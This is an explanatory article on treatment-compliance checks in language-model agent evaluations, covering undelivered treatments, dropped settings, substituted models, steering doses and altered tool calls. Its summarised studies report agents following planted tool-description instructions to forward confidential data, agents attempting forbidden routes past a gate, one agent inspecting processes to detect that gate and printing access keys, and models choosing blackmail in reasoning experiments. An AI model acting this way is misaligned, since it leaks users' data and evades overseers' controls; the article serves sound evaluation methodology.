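# Treatment-compliance checks in language-model agent evaluations

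## What a treatment-compliance check is and why agent evaluations need one

A treatment-compliance check establishes whether the intervention in an experiment took place in each run. In experiments on language-model agents, the intervention may be an extra tool, a new instruction, a changed setting or a faked tool result. Experimenters compare runs that should have received the intervention with runs that should not have, and attribute the difference in results to it. That inference fails if the intervention never reached the first group. This can happen without any error message, so the runs finish and the scores look ordinary even though the two groups differ only in their labels.

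An *agent* is a language model that works on a task in a loop. At each step it produces either an answer or a *tool call*, which is a request such as "run this Python program", and it continues until it finishes or runs out of budget. The model only produces text. The software around it, the *harness*, builds each prompt, recognises and carries out tool calls, puts their results into the next prompt, and records what happens. A *run* is one attempt by the agent at one task under one experimental condition. The *treatment* is the change whose effect the experimenter wants to measure, and an *arm* is the set of runs assigned to one condition, either treatment or control.

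The term *compliance* comes from clinical trials, where compliant patients take their assigned drug. Here it means that a run received its assigned treatment. It does not mean that a model obeyed a rule or a company obeyed a law.

### An experiment with a Python tool

In a hypothetical experiment, a team tests whether a Python tool, which lets an agent write and run small programs, helps it solve tasks. The agent solves 100 of 200 tasks (50%) in the control arm, without the tool, and 112 of 200 (56%) in the treated arm, with the tool. Python therefore appears to add 6 percentage points.

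According to the harness's logs, the agent called the tool in 90 of the 200 treated runs (the "Python arm"), and its code executed without error in 60 of those 90. The other 140 runs never had a working Python result, because the agent made no call in 110 of them and produced no working code in the other 30.

Readers cannot interpret the 6-point difference without those two numbers. If all 200 treated runs had executed code, 6 points would be a fair estimate of what working Python adds on these tasks. If none had, Python's computations could not have produced the 12 extra solutions, and the gap would have to come from chance or a side effect of adding the tool. The solution counts, 100 and 112, would be the same in both cases. With 60 successful executions, the 6 points are an average over 60 runs in which Python worked and 140 in which it did not. The benefit where it worked may be much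 larger than 6 points, or it may be zero, since chance alone can produce such a gap at this sample size.

It would also be a mistake to treat the 110 runs without a call as extra control runs, because their prompts, if all went to plan, contained a description of the tool. Zhang (2026), in *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, a review of how researchers evaluate agents' tools and skills, points out that the names and descriptions of skills (stored procedures that an agent can load when needed) can change behaviour even when the agent never invokes one. A longer prompt can also change behaviour.

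### The chain from assignment to use

Between the experimenter's plan and any effect on the outcome lies a series of events, and an intervention can stop at each of them.

| Event | What happens in a treated run of the Python experiment | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned | The plan places the run in the treated arm | 200 |
| Configured | The harness starts the run with the Python tool switched on | no count |
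| Delivered | The tool's description goes out with the request and reaches the model's interface | no count |
| Visible to the model | The description stands in the text that the model actually processes | no count |
| Called | The model produces a request to run code | 90 |
| Executed | The program runs and produces a result without error | 60 |
| Returned | The harness puts that result into the model's next prompt | no count |
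| Used | The agent's later steps or its answer depend on the result | no count |

Not every treatment needs all eight. For example, an added instruction has nothing to call or execute, and sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, is never visible to the model.

The agent presumably had the tool in view in the 90 runs where it made a call. The counts don't show whether the agent in the other 110 runs had the tool and ignored it, or never had it because of a configuration fault. Ignoring the tool would be a finding about the agent, while a configuration fault would be a bug that the team would have to fix before running the arm again.

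Researchers therefore have to say which of these events they count as compliance. In the Python arm, compliance is 100% if they count assignment, 45% if they count calls, and 30% if they count error-free execution. Zhang makes similar distinctions for agents that retrieve tools and skills from a library. A retrieval request that returns nothing is different from one that returns candidates. A skill counts as loaded when its body enters the context. A tool counts as executed when the agent or harness issues a call and the call returns. Content counts as followed only when the agent's later actions depend on it, by the study's own definition. The choice of event changes both the share of runs that "triggered" the treatment and which runs are in that group. The last event, use, is the hardest to establish because a log shows that a result came back but not whether it made any difference. Researchers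 have to infer use from behaviour, for example by annotating what the agent did next.

Which event to check depends on the claim. For a developer deciding whether to ship the tool, the treatment is the offer of Python, so an agent ignoring it is part of the result, and there is no reason to look only for runs in which the agent behaved as hoped. The check is then whether the tool was visible to the model, and if it was, the 110 runs without a call belong in the analysis. Comparing the arms as assigned shows, in Zhang's terms, whether the module should be switched on. But the conclusion that "computation does not help this model" is a claim about execution, and 140 of the 200 runs have no bearing on it.

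### Void arms and null results

A *null result* is a finding that the outcomes of the arms did not differ detectably when the treatment took place as specified. An arm is *void* when the treatment did not take place as specified, so its outcome supports no conclusion about the treatment. A void arm can show a difference of any size, including zero. If it shows a 6-point difference in the direction the experimenter hoped for, the experimenter is much less likely to check whether the treatment took place as specified.

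Most arms with compliance problems receive some of the intended treatment, but not all of it. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) describes a trial at the University of California, Los Angeles that compared two AI scribes, tools that listen to a medical consultation and draft the notes, with usual care across 238 physicians. One scribe cut the time spent in notes by 9.5%. The other cut it by 1.7%, which was not significant (the confidence interval ran from a 9.4% reduction to a 5.9% increase). Physicians used the tools in only about 30–34% of visits, and roughly 15% of those assigned a scribe never used it. The second scribe's arm is still informative because thousands of visits did involve the tool. Its null result fairly measures the effect of giving physicians the scribe under those conditions, but is a poor measure of what the scribe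 does in visits where they turn it on. Lobentanzer notes that low compliance generally shrinks the *intention-to-treat effect*, the difference between arms as assigned, even when the benefit per use is real.

There is no natural threshold for how much compliance an arm needs before its results can be interpreted. Experimenters can set one with a *compliance gate*, a rule stating the required compliance, which they fix before seeing any outcome.

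### Non-events, Type III errors and manipulation checks

Evaluators of social programmes met this problem half a century ago because their results kept coming out near zero. Rossi (1978), looking back on a decade of such research, wrote that if any empirical law was emerging, it was that "the expected value for any measured effect of a social program is zero". A zero can mean either that the programme does not work or that nobody carried it out.

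W. W. Charters and John Jones named the second explanation in the title of a 1973 *Educational Researcher* article, "On the Risk of Appraising Non-Events in Program Evaluation". A non-event is a programme that exists in the evaluation's design but not in the classroom. Hall and Loucks (1977), in *A Developmental Model for Determining Whether the Treatment is Actually Implemented*, called it "essential to the interpretation of any study" to determine whether the treatment is in use and how. Their scale distinguishes eight Levels of Use, which they reported could be measured reliably. Much like the chain above, it is meant to stop evaluators from counting people as users just because they were assigned the treatment.

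Lee Sechrest and Robin Redner reviewed studies of correctional programmes for the National Criminal Justice Reference Service's *How Well Does It Work?* (1979). They found that most measured neither the strength of the treatment (how intensive it was) nor its integrity (how consistently staff delivered what was planned). In *Assessing Treatment Implementation Amid the Slings and Arrows of Reality* (1984), Rezmovic drew on an evaluation of services for ex-offenders in Chicago and reported that evaluators have great difficulty establishing why a project failed when the treatment is poorly documented.

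Programme evaluators also call this mistake a *Type III error*, extending the statistical terms Type I error (a false alarm) and Type II error (a missed effect). *We start where we are* (2022), a study of how researchers assess fidelity, defines it as blaming a null result on the intervention when the real cause is that nobody implemented it as intended. The term was in use by 1982, when Rezmovic's *Program implementation and evaluation results* re-examined Type III error in a field experiment. The label is risky to borrow because Mitroff and Bonoma, also writing about evaluation research, defined an "error of the third kind" as the probability of conducting the wrong experiment, which concerns the question being tested rather than the delivery of the intervention.

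Health and behavioural researchers call the same concern *treatment fidelity* or *implementation fidelity*. *A conceptual framework for implementation fidelity* (2007) treats fidelity as a moderator, a factor that alters how strongly an intervention affects its outcome, and cites a parent-training programme whose effect on parenting was much smaller where fidelity was low. *Program integrity in primary and early secondary prevention* (1998) examined 162 outcome studies of prevention programmes from 1980 to 1994. Only 39 specified a procedure for documenting fidelity, and only 13 of those (8% of the total) accounted for variations in fidelity when analysing effects.

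The closest precedent for an agent log comes from an online programme to prevent childhood obesity. *A Feasibility and Efficacy Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Preventative Program* (2012), a trial protocol, planned separate measures of three events. Log-in codes would show whether participants opened the material, the date and duration of activity would show whether they spent enough time on it, and quizzes they could not skip would show whether they took anything in.

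Psychologists use a similar test, called a *manipulation check*, because they often want to change a state of mind and cannot see whether they have. For example, an experimenter may show an upsetting film to study the effects of anxiety. *How do manipulation checks interfere with the inference of causal relationships?* (2024) describes the check as a separate measure of whether the treatment produced the intended internal state, such as an anxiety questionnaire given to both groups. This is stricter than checking that the treatment was delivered, since the film may have played to the end without upsetting anyone.

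It is hard to tell from publications how often such checks fail. *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction* (2024), a meta-analysis of experiments that manipulated people's thinking before a moral judgment, calls manipulation checks essential for ruling out the explanation that the manipulation did not work. It drew 58 effect sizes from studies with at least one check and 51 from studies that reported none. Researchers reported a successful check for 56 of the 58. Failed checks may be that rare, or experiments with failed checks may tend to go unpublished, and the counts fit both explanations. Because the meta-analysis had almost no failed checks to compare with the successful ones, its finding that check status made no significant difference to the pooled effect carries little weight.

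A check can also disturb what it measures. Hauser, Ellsworth and Gonzalez (2018), in *Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?*, warn that asking participants about their state can amplify the manipulation, undo it or interact with it. This problem applies to agents only when the check interrupts the run, not when someone reads the harness's log afterwards. For example, stopping a run to ask the model whether it has noticed the Python tool adds text to its context and may well prompt a call it would not otherwise have made.

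### Scoring, rule-following and valid outcomes

Scoring the task is separate from checking the treatment, because an agent can solve a task without using the treatment, or use it and still fail. In the Python arm, 112 runs solved their task and 60 executed code, but these totals don't show how many runs did both. All 60 could be among the 112, or none. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), a study of agents on long security tasks, makes a related distinction. It uses "task failure" only for runs in which the agent operates normally but does not complete the task. It records runs lost to other causes under a separate heading instead of silently rerunning or replacing them.

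Treatment compliance is easily confused with rule-following, because ordinary English calls both "compliance". Suppose the treatment is an instruction not to open a certain file. The treatment-compliance check establishes whether the instruction was in the prompt. The outcome is whether the agent then opened the file. If the instruction arrived intact and the agent opened the file anyway, the run is compliant in the sense used here. Discarding it as "non-compliant" would remove the behaviour under study.

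An experiment can fail to deliver its treatment, or it can deliver the treatment and measure the result badly. Ahmed and Abbas (2026), in *Labels Are Not Endpoints*, found both faults in one of their own experiments. They had tested whether agents forward confidential data when the descriptions of their tools contain planted instructions to do so, and had collected 10,200 rows of results from four small open models. When they traced the rows back to the text sent to the models, they found that some arms were void because the treatment had never been delivered. A ledger of 234 rows listed attack texts from published benchmarks, but the software had set the retrieved content, where those texts belonged, to "none". The conditions labelled as different defences had produced identical prompts and outputs.

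The planted tool descriptions, however, did reach the models. The problem was that the grader used the treatment label as one of its inputs. It could count a run as a successful attack only if the run was labelled as poisoned, so no control run could count as one, whatever the agent did. Ahmed and Abbas demonstrated this by holding an agent's behaviour fixed, an entirely authorised use of two tools, and changing only the label, which changed the verdict from benign to attack success. A grader blind to the label reclassified 58 supposed attacks or attempted hijacks as authorised, harmless completions. Three verified transfers of protected data and one case of unauthorised forwarding remained after the correction. A compliance check would not have caught the faulty grader, because it tests whether the treatment reached the models. The missing attack texts were a separate problem that repairing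 the grader could not have fixed.

A treatment may arrive in full and still be the wrong treatment. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) gives the example of a prompt meant to put a model under social pressure: "Everyone agrees with X. What do you think?" The model's answers may shift because such phrases go with agreement in the training data, not because of anything like a person's fear of exclusion. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) treats the validity of the manipulation and the validity of the measure as separate questions. A compliance check only establishes that the sentence was in the prompt, which is necessary before either question can be considered but doesn't answer them.

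### Silent failure in safety testing

Safety tests look for things that developers hope not to find, such as a dangerous capability or a readiness to carry out a planted instruction. In these tests, negative findings depend more on the treatment having worked than positive ones do. If an agent completes a dangerous task, it has the capability, even if something else in the harness was faulty. But a finding that the agent cannot complete the task even with better tools depends on those tools having worked. Evaluators may still scrutinize negative findings less, because they are reassuring and because a broken tool and an incapable model can produce the same scores of zero.

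The direction of the error depends on which arm failed. If planted instructions never reach the agent, it appears to resist attack. If a defence never switches on, it appears useless, and a team may drop something that works. Ahmed and Abbas conclude that their experiment supports no estimate of how well the defences performed, which is the right conclusion when the treatment was not delivered. They treat malformed output with the same care. Their 10,200 rows contained 180 distinct requests to the models, and the corrected grader could interpret the output from only 96 of these. The other 84 contain no successful attacks, so counting every case without a successful attack as resistance would have credited the models with resisting 84 times. Ahmed and Abbas class such cases as structurally invalid and state that they do not indicate resistance.

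Trials with human participants offer a precedent for building a compliance check into a safety study. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested whether language models help novices with biology tasks, and it used logged events to define adherence. Participants had to interact with their assigned platform at least once. They also had to either attend at least 35 of 39 sessions, being present for 90% of each, or succeed at all five tasks before the study ended. A blinded, independent committee of three used attendance logs and task-completion times to decide who met both conditions, and the researchers used that group to estimate the effect under ideal adherence. The attendance requirement is strict, but a single query in the whole study satisfies the engagement requirement, so the group can include people who barely used the model. An agent's harness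 can record every call in every run, so experimenters could require a later event, such as a returned result, and check for it on each task.

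## Instructions, settings and model versions that never reach the run

Sometimes a script copies the name of a run's assigned arm, such as "defence B" or "high effort", into the results even though the model never received the text or setting that the name refers to.

### Attack texts and defences that existed only as labels

In their experiment on agents that handle confidential data, Ahmed and Abbas planned to vary the descriptions of the agent's tools, the attack texts the agent would come across while working, and the defences against those attacks. Only the tool descriptions actually varied.

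Each row in the ledger of attack texts had a field for a *hash*, a short fingerprint computed from a text. These fields were null, so no row was tied to a text, and the retrieved content was "none". The rows still had labels for attack identifier and family, so someone could have used the results to rank the attacks by family, but any differences would have come from something other than the attacks.

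The defence labels also had no effect. In 168 groups of duplicate rows, the labels differed but the prompt and the agent's actions were the same. The rows meant to measure whether agents could still do useful work were copies of the clean requests.

Identical outputs were a useful clue because Ahmed and Abbas used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable next token, so the same prompt always gives the same output. Agents usually run with some randomness in their word choices. With that randomness, two arms with identical prompts would have produced different outputs and slightly different scores, and one of the empty defences would have come out ahead by chance.

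The campaign had the usual engineering safeguards: frozen source code, content hashes, negative controls and a passing test suite. These made the software behave consistently, but they did not help because it consistently left out the attack texts.

Two treatments did reach the models. One put an instruction to forward confidential records into the descriptions of individual tools, and the other put it into a general notice about what the tools could do. Ahmed and Abbas confirmed that both reached the models in 60 matched sets of three requests. Each set used one model and one scenario, with one request containing the clean tool text and the other two containing the poisoned versions. The requests in each set differed only in their tool text.

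The campaign also contained much less data than its 10,200 rows suggested. The rows came from only 180 distinct requests, which combined 15 tasks with three versions of the tool text and four models. The software had repeated each request between 11 and 162 times, and under greedy decoding a repeat shows only that the software is deterministic. Treating all the rows as independent would have made confidence intervals roughly seven times too narrow.

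Of the 180 requests, 168 gave the agent several tools, with 56 requests for each of three versions of the tool text (clean, poisoned notice and poisoned descriptions). Agents sent protected data to an unauthorised destination in none of the clean requests, one with the poisoned notice and two with the poisoned descriptions. All three cases came from one model, and in the matching clean requests that model did only what the user had authorised. Ahmed and Abbas present them as verified cases and decline to estimate an effect from them, which is sensible given only three cases in two scenarios.

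### Parameters dropped on the way to the model

Settings can be lost in a similar way. Suppose a team tests whether an agent does better with high *reasoning effort*, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it answers. The harness's request may pass through a client library and a gateway (a service that forwards requests to several providers) before it reaches the provider. If one of these does not support the setting, it may return an error, which stops the run, or it may ignore the setting and return a normal answer. Some gateways discard unsupported parameters on purpose, so that the same program works with many models.

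Both arms then run at the default effort. The harness's log still shows "high" for the treated arm, because the harness recorded the setting it sent. The team finds no difference and concludes that extra thinking does not help.

The response is better evidence than the request of whether a reasoning-effort setting reached the model. Many providers report how many tokens a model used for reasoning, and if the high-effort arm used no more than the low-effort arm, the setting probably did not reach the model. This isn't conclusive, because a model may need little reasoning on easy tasks whatever its setting. The comparison should therefore include tasks known to be hard.

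Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested six model configurations, including the "low" and "high" settings of one Gemini model. Jhang states that the recorded identifiers show which configuration the study requested, and that nobody independently verified how the provider routed the requests. For the configurations run through command-line tools, Jhang also could not fully observe the provider's system prompt and sampling controls. A clear difference between the low and high results would be some evidence that the setting was applied, but similar results could mean either that the setting has no effect or that it was never applied.

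### Tool updates and substituted models

A command-line coding agent typically bundles the harness, standing instructions to the model, tool descriptions and a default model. An automatic update can change any of these. If all the control runs happen before the update and all the treated runs after it, the update becomes an unplanned second treatment. Alternating between control and treated runs spreads the update's effect over both arms, but the results then come from a mixture of two versions.

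As a simple safeguard, the harness can compare the installed version with the planned one before each batch and stop if they differ. Jhang fixed the models and versions in advance, including a particular pre-release build of the Codex tool. Jhang published the plan on 22 October 2026 and issued an addendum two days later, before formal data collection with Codex began, that changed which Codex program the study would use. A second addendum recorded decisions to stop sessions and what to do with the stopped sessions.

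Collection for the high-effort Gemini configuration was interrupted, and a second period supplied 653 of its 3,702 results. Jhang kept separate records for the two periods, which make it possible to check whether the service changed in between. Jhang treats any differences between the periods as exploratory, because the second batch also contained different items.

Even when the tool's version is fixed, the provider may serve a different model from the one in the plan. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, tested how a one-page rules file affects the behaviour of four coding agents. The three arms used no file, the rules file, or a neutral file of about the same length. The plan named a model for each agent, but the records differed from the plan for three of them.

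| Agent | Model in the plan | Model requested at run time | Model in the tool's records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | claude-opus-5-5 | none, so the tool's default | claude-opus-5-5 in all 276 steps |
| Codex CLI | gpt-5.6-sol | none, so the tool's default | gpt-6.1-sol in all 169 session files |
| Gemini CLI | gemini-3.8-flash | gemini-3.8-flash | that model alone in 49 steps, together with gemini-3-flash-preview in 62 |
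| OpenCode | deepseek-chat | deepseek-chat, an alias | no model name |

Dhuri had stated before the run that the Codex model was fixed and recorded for each run, but this was wrong because the command lacked the option that selects a model. The Claude Code command lacked it too, but its default happened to match the plan. Dhuri recovered the Codex model's name from the tool's session files, which matched the provider's usage page.

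The damage from a substitution depends on whether it affects the arms equally. With the rules file, the share of hidden tests that Codex CLI passed fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. Every arm used gpt-6.1-sol, so the comparison between arms still holds, but it applies only to gpt-6.1-sol and not to the planned model. The Gemini records are harder to interpret because Dhuri did not split the results by model. If one arm used the preview model more than another, part of any difference between the arms would come from the models.

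OpenCode's alias makes the study harder to repeat, because a provider can point an alias at a new model at any time. Even a precise name is limited evidence, because it is the provider's own report and the provider could change how it runs the model without changing the name.

### Text lost to truncation or summarisation

A treatment can reach the model at step 1 of a run and be gone by step 40. Models accept only a limited amount of text, so a harness may drop the oldest messages as a run grows, cut long tool results short, or replace the history with a summary. A sentence planted at the end of a long file never reaches the model if the harness passes on only the beginning. A summary may keep an instruction but weaken it, for example by turning "never delete files in this folder" into "be careful with this folder".

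In each of these cases, a log of the first prompt would show the full treatment. To establish that the agent had it throughout the run, experimenters have to check the text the model received at later steps, especially the step where the behaviour of interest could occur.

When a run exceeds the context limit, the loss of text is unlikely to be random. Long runs lose more text, and runs are often long because the task is hard. An instruction may therefore be present on easy tasks and missing on hard ones, so that it seems to stop working as tasks get harder. A treatment that adds several pages to the prompt also makes the treated arm reach the limit sooner than the control arm, and the treated arm may lose part of the task description. A drop in its score would then be due to the treatment's length rather than its content.

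Dhuri's neutral file guards against part of this problem by giving a comparison arm a similar amount of extra text. Dhuri also planned, but never ran, an arm that would repeat the rules at every step, which could have helped test whether the rules' influence faded over a task.

### Treatment in the control arm

Control runs can also receive the treatment by mistake, for example through a shared file, a memory that persists between runs, or a default that someone forgot to switch off. Dhuri's study lost its central comparison this way.

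Three of the agents faced temptations in a mock service, such as a documented route marked "do not use" that would have completed the job. A *gate* between the agent and the service could block forbidden requests. Dhuri planned to run the no-file and rules-file arms both with and without the gate. The runs without it would have shown how agents behave with only a rules file, or nothing, to restrain them. But the script switched the gate on for all 90 runs in those two arms and off for the 45 runs with the neutral file.

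The gate made it impossible for a forbidden request to succeed in the 90 gated runs, so the zero successes in both arms are not evidence about the rules file's effect. The gate's log shows that an agent tried to cross a boundary in 3 of the 45 runs without the file and 2 of the 45 with it. All five attempts came from OpenCode, the agent whose exact model is unknown. Without the gate, the same kinds of request reached the service in 7 of the 45 neutral-file runs. Those runs cannot replace the missing control runs because they differed from the gated runs in their file as well as in having no gate, and the script ran them after the other two arms.

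On three successive days before the run, Dhuri wrote in the working log that the script matched the plan. Dhuri discovered the error on 12 November, 18 days after the runs ended, while reading the gate's logs.

In one scenario, the gate also removed another treatment, an instruction planted in a status message from the service. Six runs in the no-file and rules-file arms therefore never contained the instruction, so they are not evidence that the agent resisted it. The three neutral-file runs did contain it.

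Information about the experiment can leak as well. In three runs, OpenCode listed the processes on its machine, and the list showed that a gate was on, but not which arm the run belonged to. Two of these runs were among the five with a forbidden attempt. The harness also left four vendors' access keys where every agent could read them. One run printed all four, but no run used another vendor's key.

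The environment that experimenters assume is also a condition to verify. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that misconfigured evaluations had reached real organisations.

### Steering vectors

Researchers who can run a model on their own machines can also change its activations, the numbers it computes at each layer. *Activation steering* adds a vector to these activations to push the model's behaviour in a chosen way. An activation *h* becomes *h* + α*u*, where *u* is the vector's direction and α is the intended strength.

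Setting α to 10 in a configuration file does not prove that the activations moved by that amount. The code may add the vector at the wrong layer or not at all, and the model will still write fluent text. Rounding can also erase a small change. In bfloat16, a common number format for running models, the next number above 1 is about 1.008, so adding 0.003 to an activation of exactly 1 leaves it at 1.

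The scale of activations also differs between models. In *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, Li and Li (2026) steered models' decisions about whether to call a tool, ask for information, answer directly or decline. They recorded both a relative dose and the absolute size of the added vector for three models.

| Model | Relative dose | Absolute size of the added vector |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0 | 41.6 |
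| Qwen3-4B | 0.25 | 6.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.125 | 0.16 |

The relative doses span a factor of 8 and the absolute sizes a factor of about 260, so reporting only the relative dose leaves out most of the variation in absolute size. The absolute sizes are still only the intended ones. To find the size actually achieved, researchers have to measure the activations with and without the added vector and take the difference, ideally both where they add the vector and at a later layer.

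In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, Pinto (2026) measured how strongly steering reached the model's final layer in agent runs. With the same coefficient at the same layer, its strength there was 0.83 to 1.16 times that in ordinary chat, across three model families. Pinto's harness also recomputed the model's stored internal states at every turn. Agents often reuse these states to save time, but reused states could have been computed before the steering began.

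Steering that arrived at a similar strength in chat and in agents did not have a similar effect. Qwen2.5-7B, steered to stop refusing requests, reached half of its maximum response at a strength of 17.0 in chat but at 6.2 as an agent. Llama-3.1-8B, steered to refuse more, needed a slightly higher strength as an agent (5.9) than in chat (4.8). Pinto examined the ratio between the effects in chat and in agents for five combinations of model and direction that had passed a validity check. In all five, steering looked stronger in agents at one strength and weaker at another. A study that tests a single strength may therefore report a difference between chat and agents that reverses at another strength.

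Steering can also be too strong. When Pinto steered OLMo-2-7B as an agent, the effect was nearly complete at strength 30 but had disappeared at 43, where the model's output was incoherent. A curve fitted through those points gave the largest positive shift in the study, and Pinto excluded that result.

Li and Li included an arm in which the added vector had size zero, and they required it to reproduce the unsteered decisions exactly before they read any results. This check catches side effects of the steering code, but it would also pass if the code never added any vector, so it cannot replace measuring the achieved size. They also tried 59 random vectors of the same size as the real one. None matched its effect in any of the three models, which is good evidence that the chosen direction mattered.

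A detector chose when to apply the steering, so it reached only some decisions. Of the 214 decisions that Qwen3-4B got right without steering, the detector left 164 alone and steered 50, one of which became wrong. The damage rate is about 0.5% over all 214 decisions, but the effect of steering on a correct decision is measured by the 2% rate over the 50 that were steered. For Qwen3-8B, the detector steered only six correct decisions and none became wrong, which is compatible with a true damage rate as high as 39%.

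### Sentences inserted into a model's reasoning

Reasoning models write out their thoughts before they answer. Experimenters can insert a sentence into this reasoning to test whether, for example, expressing doubt would change the decision, but the model may ignore the inserted sentence. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) inserted sentences that expressed doubt, ethical concerns or alternative options into the reasoning of models in blackmail and whistleblowing scenarios. They wrote some of the sentences by hand and took others from different models or from the same model in a different context. They also had the model generate many continuations at the chosen point and kept those with the intended meaning (*resampled* sentences).

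The researchers then examined the text immediately around each insertion. The following shares of insertions had no effect there.

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail | Whistleblowing |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 24.5% | 14.0% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 25.7% |
| Same model, different context | 27.6% | 17.8% |
| Resampled | 11.4% | 7.1% |

The gap was much wider in the final decisions. Sentences from the first three sources barely changed how often models chose blackmail or whistleblowing, whereas resampled sentences reduced it by up to 100%. The models' immediate reactions explain only part of this gap. In the blackmail scenario, 64.7% of handwritten sentences shifted the model's plan in the text that followed, almost as many as the 67.4% for resampled ones. Apparently, the models often went back to their earlier plan later on.

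A log that contains the inserted sentence therefore shows that it was delivered, but not whether the model used it. If a handwritten expression of doubt doesn't change the decision, that is weak evidence that doubt plays no part in it. Resampling has a weakness too, because a sentence the model generates may contain more than the intended doubt, such as the beginning of a new plan, which may account for part of the larger effect.

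Deleting a sentence is also unreliable because the model may write the same thing again a few lines later. Macar and colleagues resampled the text each time the deleted content came back, and counted how many interventions it took to keep it out. Statements of self-preservation disappeared after about one to four interventions and had almost no influence on the decision to blackmail. Sentences that planned the blackmail were harder to remove, and removing them affected the decision more. If the idea returns after a single deletion, the run has not received the treatment "without this idea", even though the log shows the deletion.

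## Tools that are not called and code that does not run

When a prompt describes a Python tool, the agent can compute with the tool only if the agent writes a call and the harness runs it. In the hypothetical Python experiment, 110 of the 200 treated runs contained no call, and another 30 contained calls but no working code. The agent may have left a working tool unused in the 110 runs, which would be a fact about the agent. In the other 30, either the agent's program or the software around it failed.

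### The path of one call

Suppose an agent has to count the failed log-ins in a server's log file. It writes a short Python program and asks the harness to run it in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment for running code. The call can fail at any step without ending the run.

| Step | What can go wrong silently |
|---|---|
| The model writes the call | It guesses the answer, or describes the command in prose |
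| The harness extracts the call | It does not recognise the call, or a safety filter blocks it |
| The harness passes the call to a shell | Quotes, backslashes or line breaks change on the way |
| The sandbox runs the program | A package is missing, a time limit cuts the program short, or an error handler substitutes a default value |
| The result returns | The connection drops, or only part of the result arrives |
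| The model reads the result | It ignores the result, or takes a partial one for complete |

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Jain, 2026), an account of four months spent getting open models to work as coding agents, reports that some models described running a command instead of calling a tool. A person skimming the transcript may read "I will now run the script" and assume the script ran. But the harness receives only ordinary text, so it executes nothing and may treat the message as the final answer. The same can happen when a model writes a tool call in the wrong format.

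Safety filters can block valid calls. In *Mingbird*, Wang and Huang (2026) describe a harness they built for small open models. They tested its guard against repeatedly reading large files, which appeared to make no difference because runs scored 0.167 both with and without it. However, in both arms, a separate filter had rejected every Python program containing the word "format", so the models could not run many ordinary scripts. The filter blocked the word because it can mean erasing a disk in a shell command, but in Python it usually refers to arranging text. The test suite had not caught the fault.

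### Commands that change before they run

A command passes through several pieces of software before it reaches a program, and each one reads it and writes it out again. Most of them treat quotes and backslashes as special characters, so `console.log("test")` can arrive as `console.log(test)`, which refers to a variable named `test` instead of the text "test".

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, measured how often this happens. They divide a call's path into five "hops": the harness packages the call as data, a wrapper hands it to a shell, the shell parses it, the operating system passes the arguments to the program, and the program parses them. If *a* is the action that the model's call denotes and *r*ᵢ is the action that arrives at hop *i*, the call executes as intended when *r*ᵢ = *a* at every hop. Otherwise, the call changed at the first hop where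 they differ. This definition separates the model's mistakes from the software's because it depends on the call as the model wrote it, regardless of what the user wanted. A wrong program that runs exactly as written therefore counts as executing as intended.

Rerunning old commands could delete files or change data, so Yang and colleagues used "witnesses". A witness keeps the harness's normal way of launching a command but replaces the final program with one that only reports what it received. They then used the receiving software's own parser to check whether the meaning had changed, since two commands can have different quotation marks and still do the same thing.

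The main data are 47,828 shell calls that two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, made on Windows for six developers at one company. Of these calls, 11,982 were "exposed", meaning that their text had a feature that made alteration possible, such as an embedded script, backslashes or a very long command. In total, 1,199 calls were altered, which is 10.0% of the exposed calls and about 2.5% of all recorded calls. The headline figure of 12.0% covers only exposed calls through Claude Code's Bash tool (902 of 7,491).

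Even those rates may not hold elsewhere. For two outside developers on Windows, only 7 of 657 exposed calls changed. On Linux, harnesses that passed the command to Bash as an argument altered no commands in a sample that included 161,214 Codex calls. Harnesses that type commands into a terminal did alter some. In public leaderboard runs of two such agents, 186 of the 245 batches of keystrokes containing a tab or an exclamation mark that Bash could expand were changed.

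Many changes to an agent's commands produce no error message. Claude Code's wrapper on Windows sometimes merged pairs of backslashes, and in 535 of 663 such calls (80.7%) the wrong action ran without any reported error. The wrapper also cut some commands short. This did cause errors, but the messages pointed to the agent's own text. Of 426 calls that failed with a Bash or Python parse error, 306 had been valid when the model wrote them. Agents recovered from 162 of these 306 failures by retrying, and abandoned or never retried the other 144.

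People who read only the transcript tend to blame the model for a failure. Yang and colleagues gave 102 failures to a language-model judge, which attributed 97 of them to the model. According to human labels, some of them corrected using execution evidence, 56 of the failures came from the path between model and program. The witness method identified 54 of those 56 and wrongly attributed one other failure to the path.

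This fault is most likely to affect an experiment when the treatment changes what the agent writes. On Windows, every call of at least 8,000 characters was altered when sent through Claude Code's Bash tool, as were 67% of calls containing a pair of backslashes. If a treatment encourages longer programs, the treatment arm would therefore lose more calls than the control arm, and the treatment could look harmful even if the programs were better.

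The path a tool call takes can also change which model appears stronger. On 135 tasks that each required a chain of dependent calls, Qwen2.5-72B solved 29 more than Hermes-3 when the tools received their arguments directly. When the calls went through Windows PowerShell, it solved 2 fewer than Hermes-3 with one way of launching commands and 3 fewer with another. To test whether altered calls had caused failures, Yang and colleagues repaired the faulty steps in the path and replayed the recorded actions. Of the 173 failed tasks with an altered call, 137 then passed, compared with none of the 187 failed tasks without one. Yang and colleagues distribute the repair software, so they have an interest in the problem appearing large, but the 187 tasks are a good control.

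### Programs that stop early or return too little

When a sandbox kills a slow program, the output up to that point may look complete. If the log-in program prints one count per file and the time limit cuts it off halfway, the agent sees a list with no sign that files are missing. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) recommends recording timeouts separately from failed tests and normal completions.

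Jarmak also warns against trusting a zero exit status, which signals success, because it describes only the final process. An agent might run `python count.py | tail -5` to see the last five lines of its output. By default, Bash reports the exit status of `tail`, which succeeds even if the Python program has crashed. A harness that records only exit statuses will then log a successful execution.

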